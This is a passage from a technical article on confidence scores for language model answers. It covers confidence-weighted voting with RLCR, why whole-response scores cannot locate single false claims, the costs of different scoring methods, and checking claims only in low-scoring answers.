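The model chooses between answering and abstaining as it writes, so a user can't change the threshold afterwards. Token probabilities would be a poor basis for a threshold, because their expected calibration error (ECE) after training was still between 0.13 and 0.35. The method also suits only short answers, since training limited responses to 16 tokens and Zhang and colleagues leave long answers to future work.

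### Choosing among several answers

A whole-response score can also help a system choose among several answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues tested two ways to do this with RLCR, which trains a model to state a calibrated confidence with its answer. *Max-confidence* is a version of best-of-N selection: the system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Confidence-weighted voting* adds up the scores of the responses that give the same answer, then picks the answer with the highest total.

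Suppose a model gives Torvik's birth year five times:

| Confidence in 1874 (wrong) | Confidence in 1881 (correct) | Confidence in 1879 (wrong) | Majority vote | Max-confidence | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.7 | none | 1874 | 1881 | 1881 |
| 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9 | 1881 | 1879 | 1881 |

In the first row, the weighted vote overrules three doubtful answers. In the second, it keeps one overconfident answer from deciding the result.

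Averaged over HotpotQA and six datasets outside the training data, confidence-weighted voting was more accurate than majority voting, max-confidence and two similar methods based on token probabilities. Accuracy kept improving as the number of responses grew.

The weighted vote improves on a majority vote only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong answers *to the same question*, which a good AUROC across different questions doesn't guarantee. If every response had the same score, the weighted vote would just be a majority vote. Damani and colleagues present the weighted vote as a benefit of calibration, but halving every confidence score would ruin calibration without changing the winner.

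RLCR's confidence scores for the same question varied noticeably more when Damani and colleagues sampled 16 complete responses than when they fixed one answer and had the model analyse its uncertainty 16 times. Averaging the repeated scores for a fixed answer improved the Brier score only modestly, since most of those scores were close together.

Voting doesn't work for biographies, because no two responses are likely to be the same. Max-confidence can choose one from a set, but the user still gets all the errors in that biography.

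### Changing part of an answer

The same score stops helping when the user wants to change only part of a response. A user who knows that one of Torvik's five claims is false and deletes one at random has a four in five chance of deleting a true one. Looking up the claims in random order would take three tries on average to reach the false one, or 13 in a biography with 25 claims. If claim scores ranked the false claim lowest, the user could find it on the first try in either case.

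The same goes for correcting a step of reasoning. A low score may justify restarting the whole solution, as Li, Yu and colleagues did with their search agents. But repairing one step requires knowing which step failed, and restarting can also replace steps that were right.

### The cost of each kind of score

The table compares the extra work each method requires for an answer with 25 claims. The figures for sample support come from the February 2026 comparison of methods, and the rest follow from how each method works.

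| Method | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence for the response | A few tokens |
| P(True) for the response | One short call |
| Agreement among whole responses | Ten more responses, plus comparisons |
| P(True) for each claim | One call to split the answer and 25 short calls |
| Sample support for each claim | Eleven generated texts and 250 comparisons by a small model |
| Looking up every claim | One call to split the answer, 25 searches and 25 judgements |

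Producing a single confidence score can make a response much longer. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model wrote an average of 249 tokens per response, compared with 92 for a model trained only for correctness. Most of the extra tokens came from the RLCR model analysing its uncertainty before stating a score. Without that analysis, it wrote 113.

A user who has already generated ten long responses can get claim scores by adding only one call to split the answer into claims and the small model's comparisons. A model trained to write a score after each sentence takes little more computation to run than one that writes a single score, but someone has to train it first. A whole-response score therefore saves the most when it replaces looking up claims or generating many samples.

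### Checking claims only in doubtful answers

A system can combine whole-response scores with claim-level checks by scoring every response as a whole and checking individual claims only in responses that score low. Suppose it produces 100 biographies with 25 claims each. Twenty are about people the model has little information about, and each contains ten false claims. The other 80 contain one false claim each. If the whole-response score exactly matches the share of true claims, each biography in the first group scores 0.6 and each in the second scores 0.96.

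With a threshold of 0.8, the system checks 500 of the 2,500 claims (20%) and finds 200 of the 280 false ones (71%). But it also releases 80 biographies that each contain an error, even though the score was perfect for its purpose. To catch a single false claim among 25, the threshold would have to be above 0.96, and the system would then check every claim.

A strict score, which estimates the probability that every claim is true, would instead trigger a check on almost every long response, because that probability falls as responses get longer. The first stage would then save little checking.

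Neither score reflects how serious an error is. In a medical leaflet with 25 claims, a wrong dose lowers the share of true claims by the same 0.04 as a wrong founding date for the manufacturer. A sensible system would check claims that could do serious harm, such as doses, whatever the overall score. It could also check a random sample of the responses that passed. In the example, fully checking just five of the 80 accepted biographies would turn up five errors, which would show that high scores do not rule out errors.
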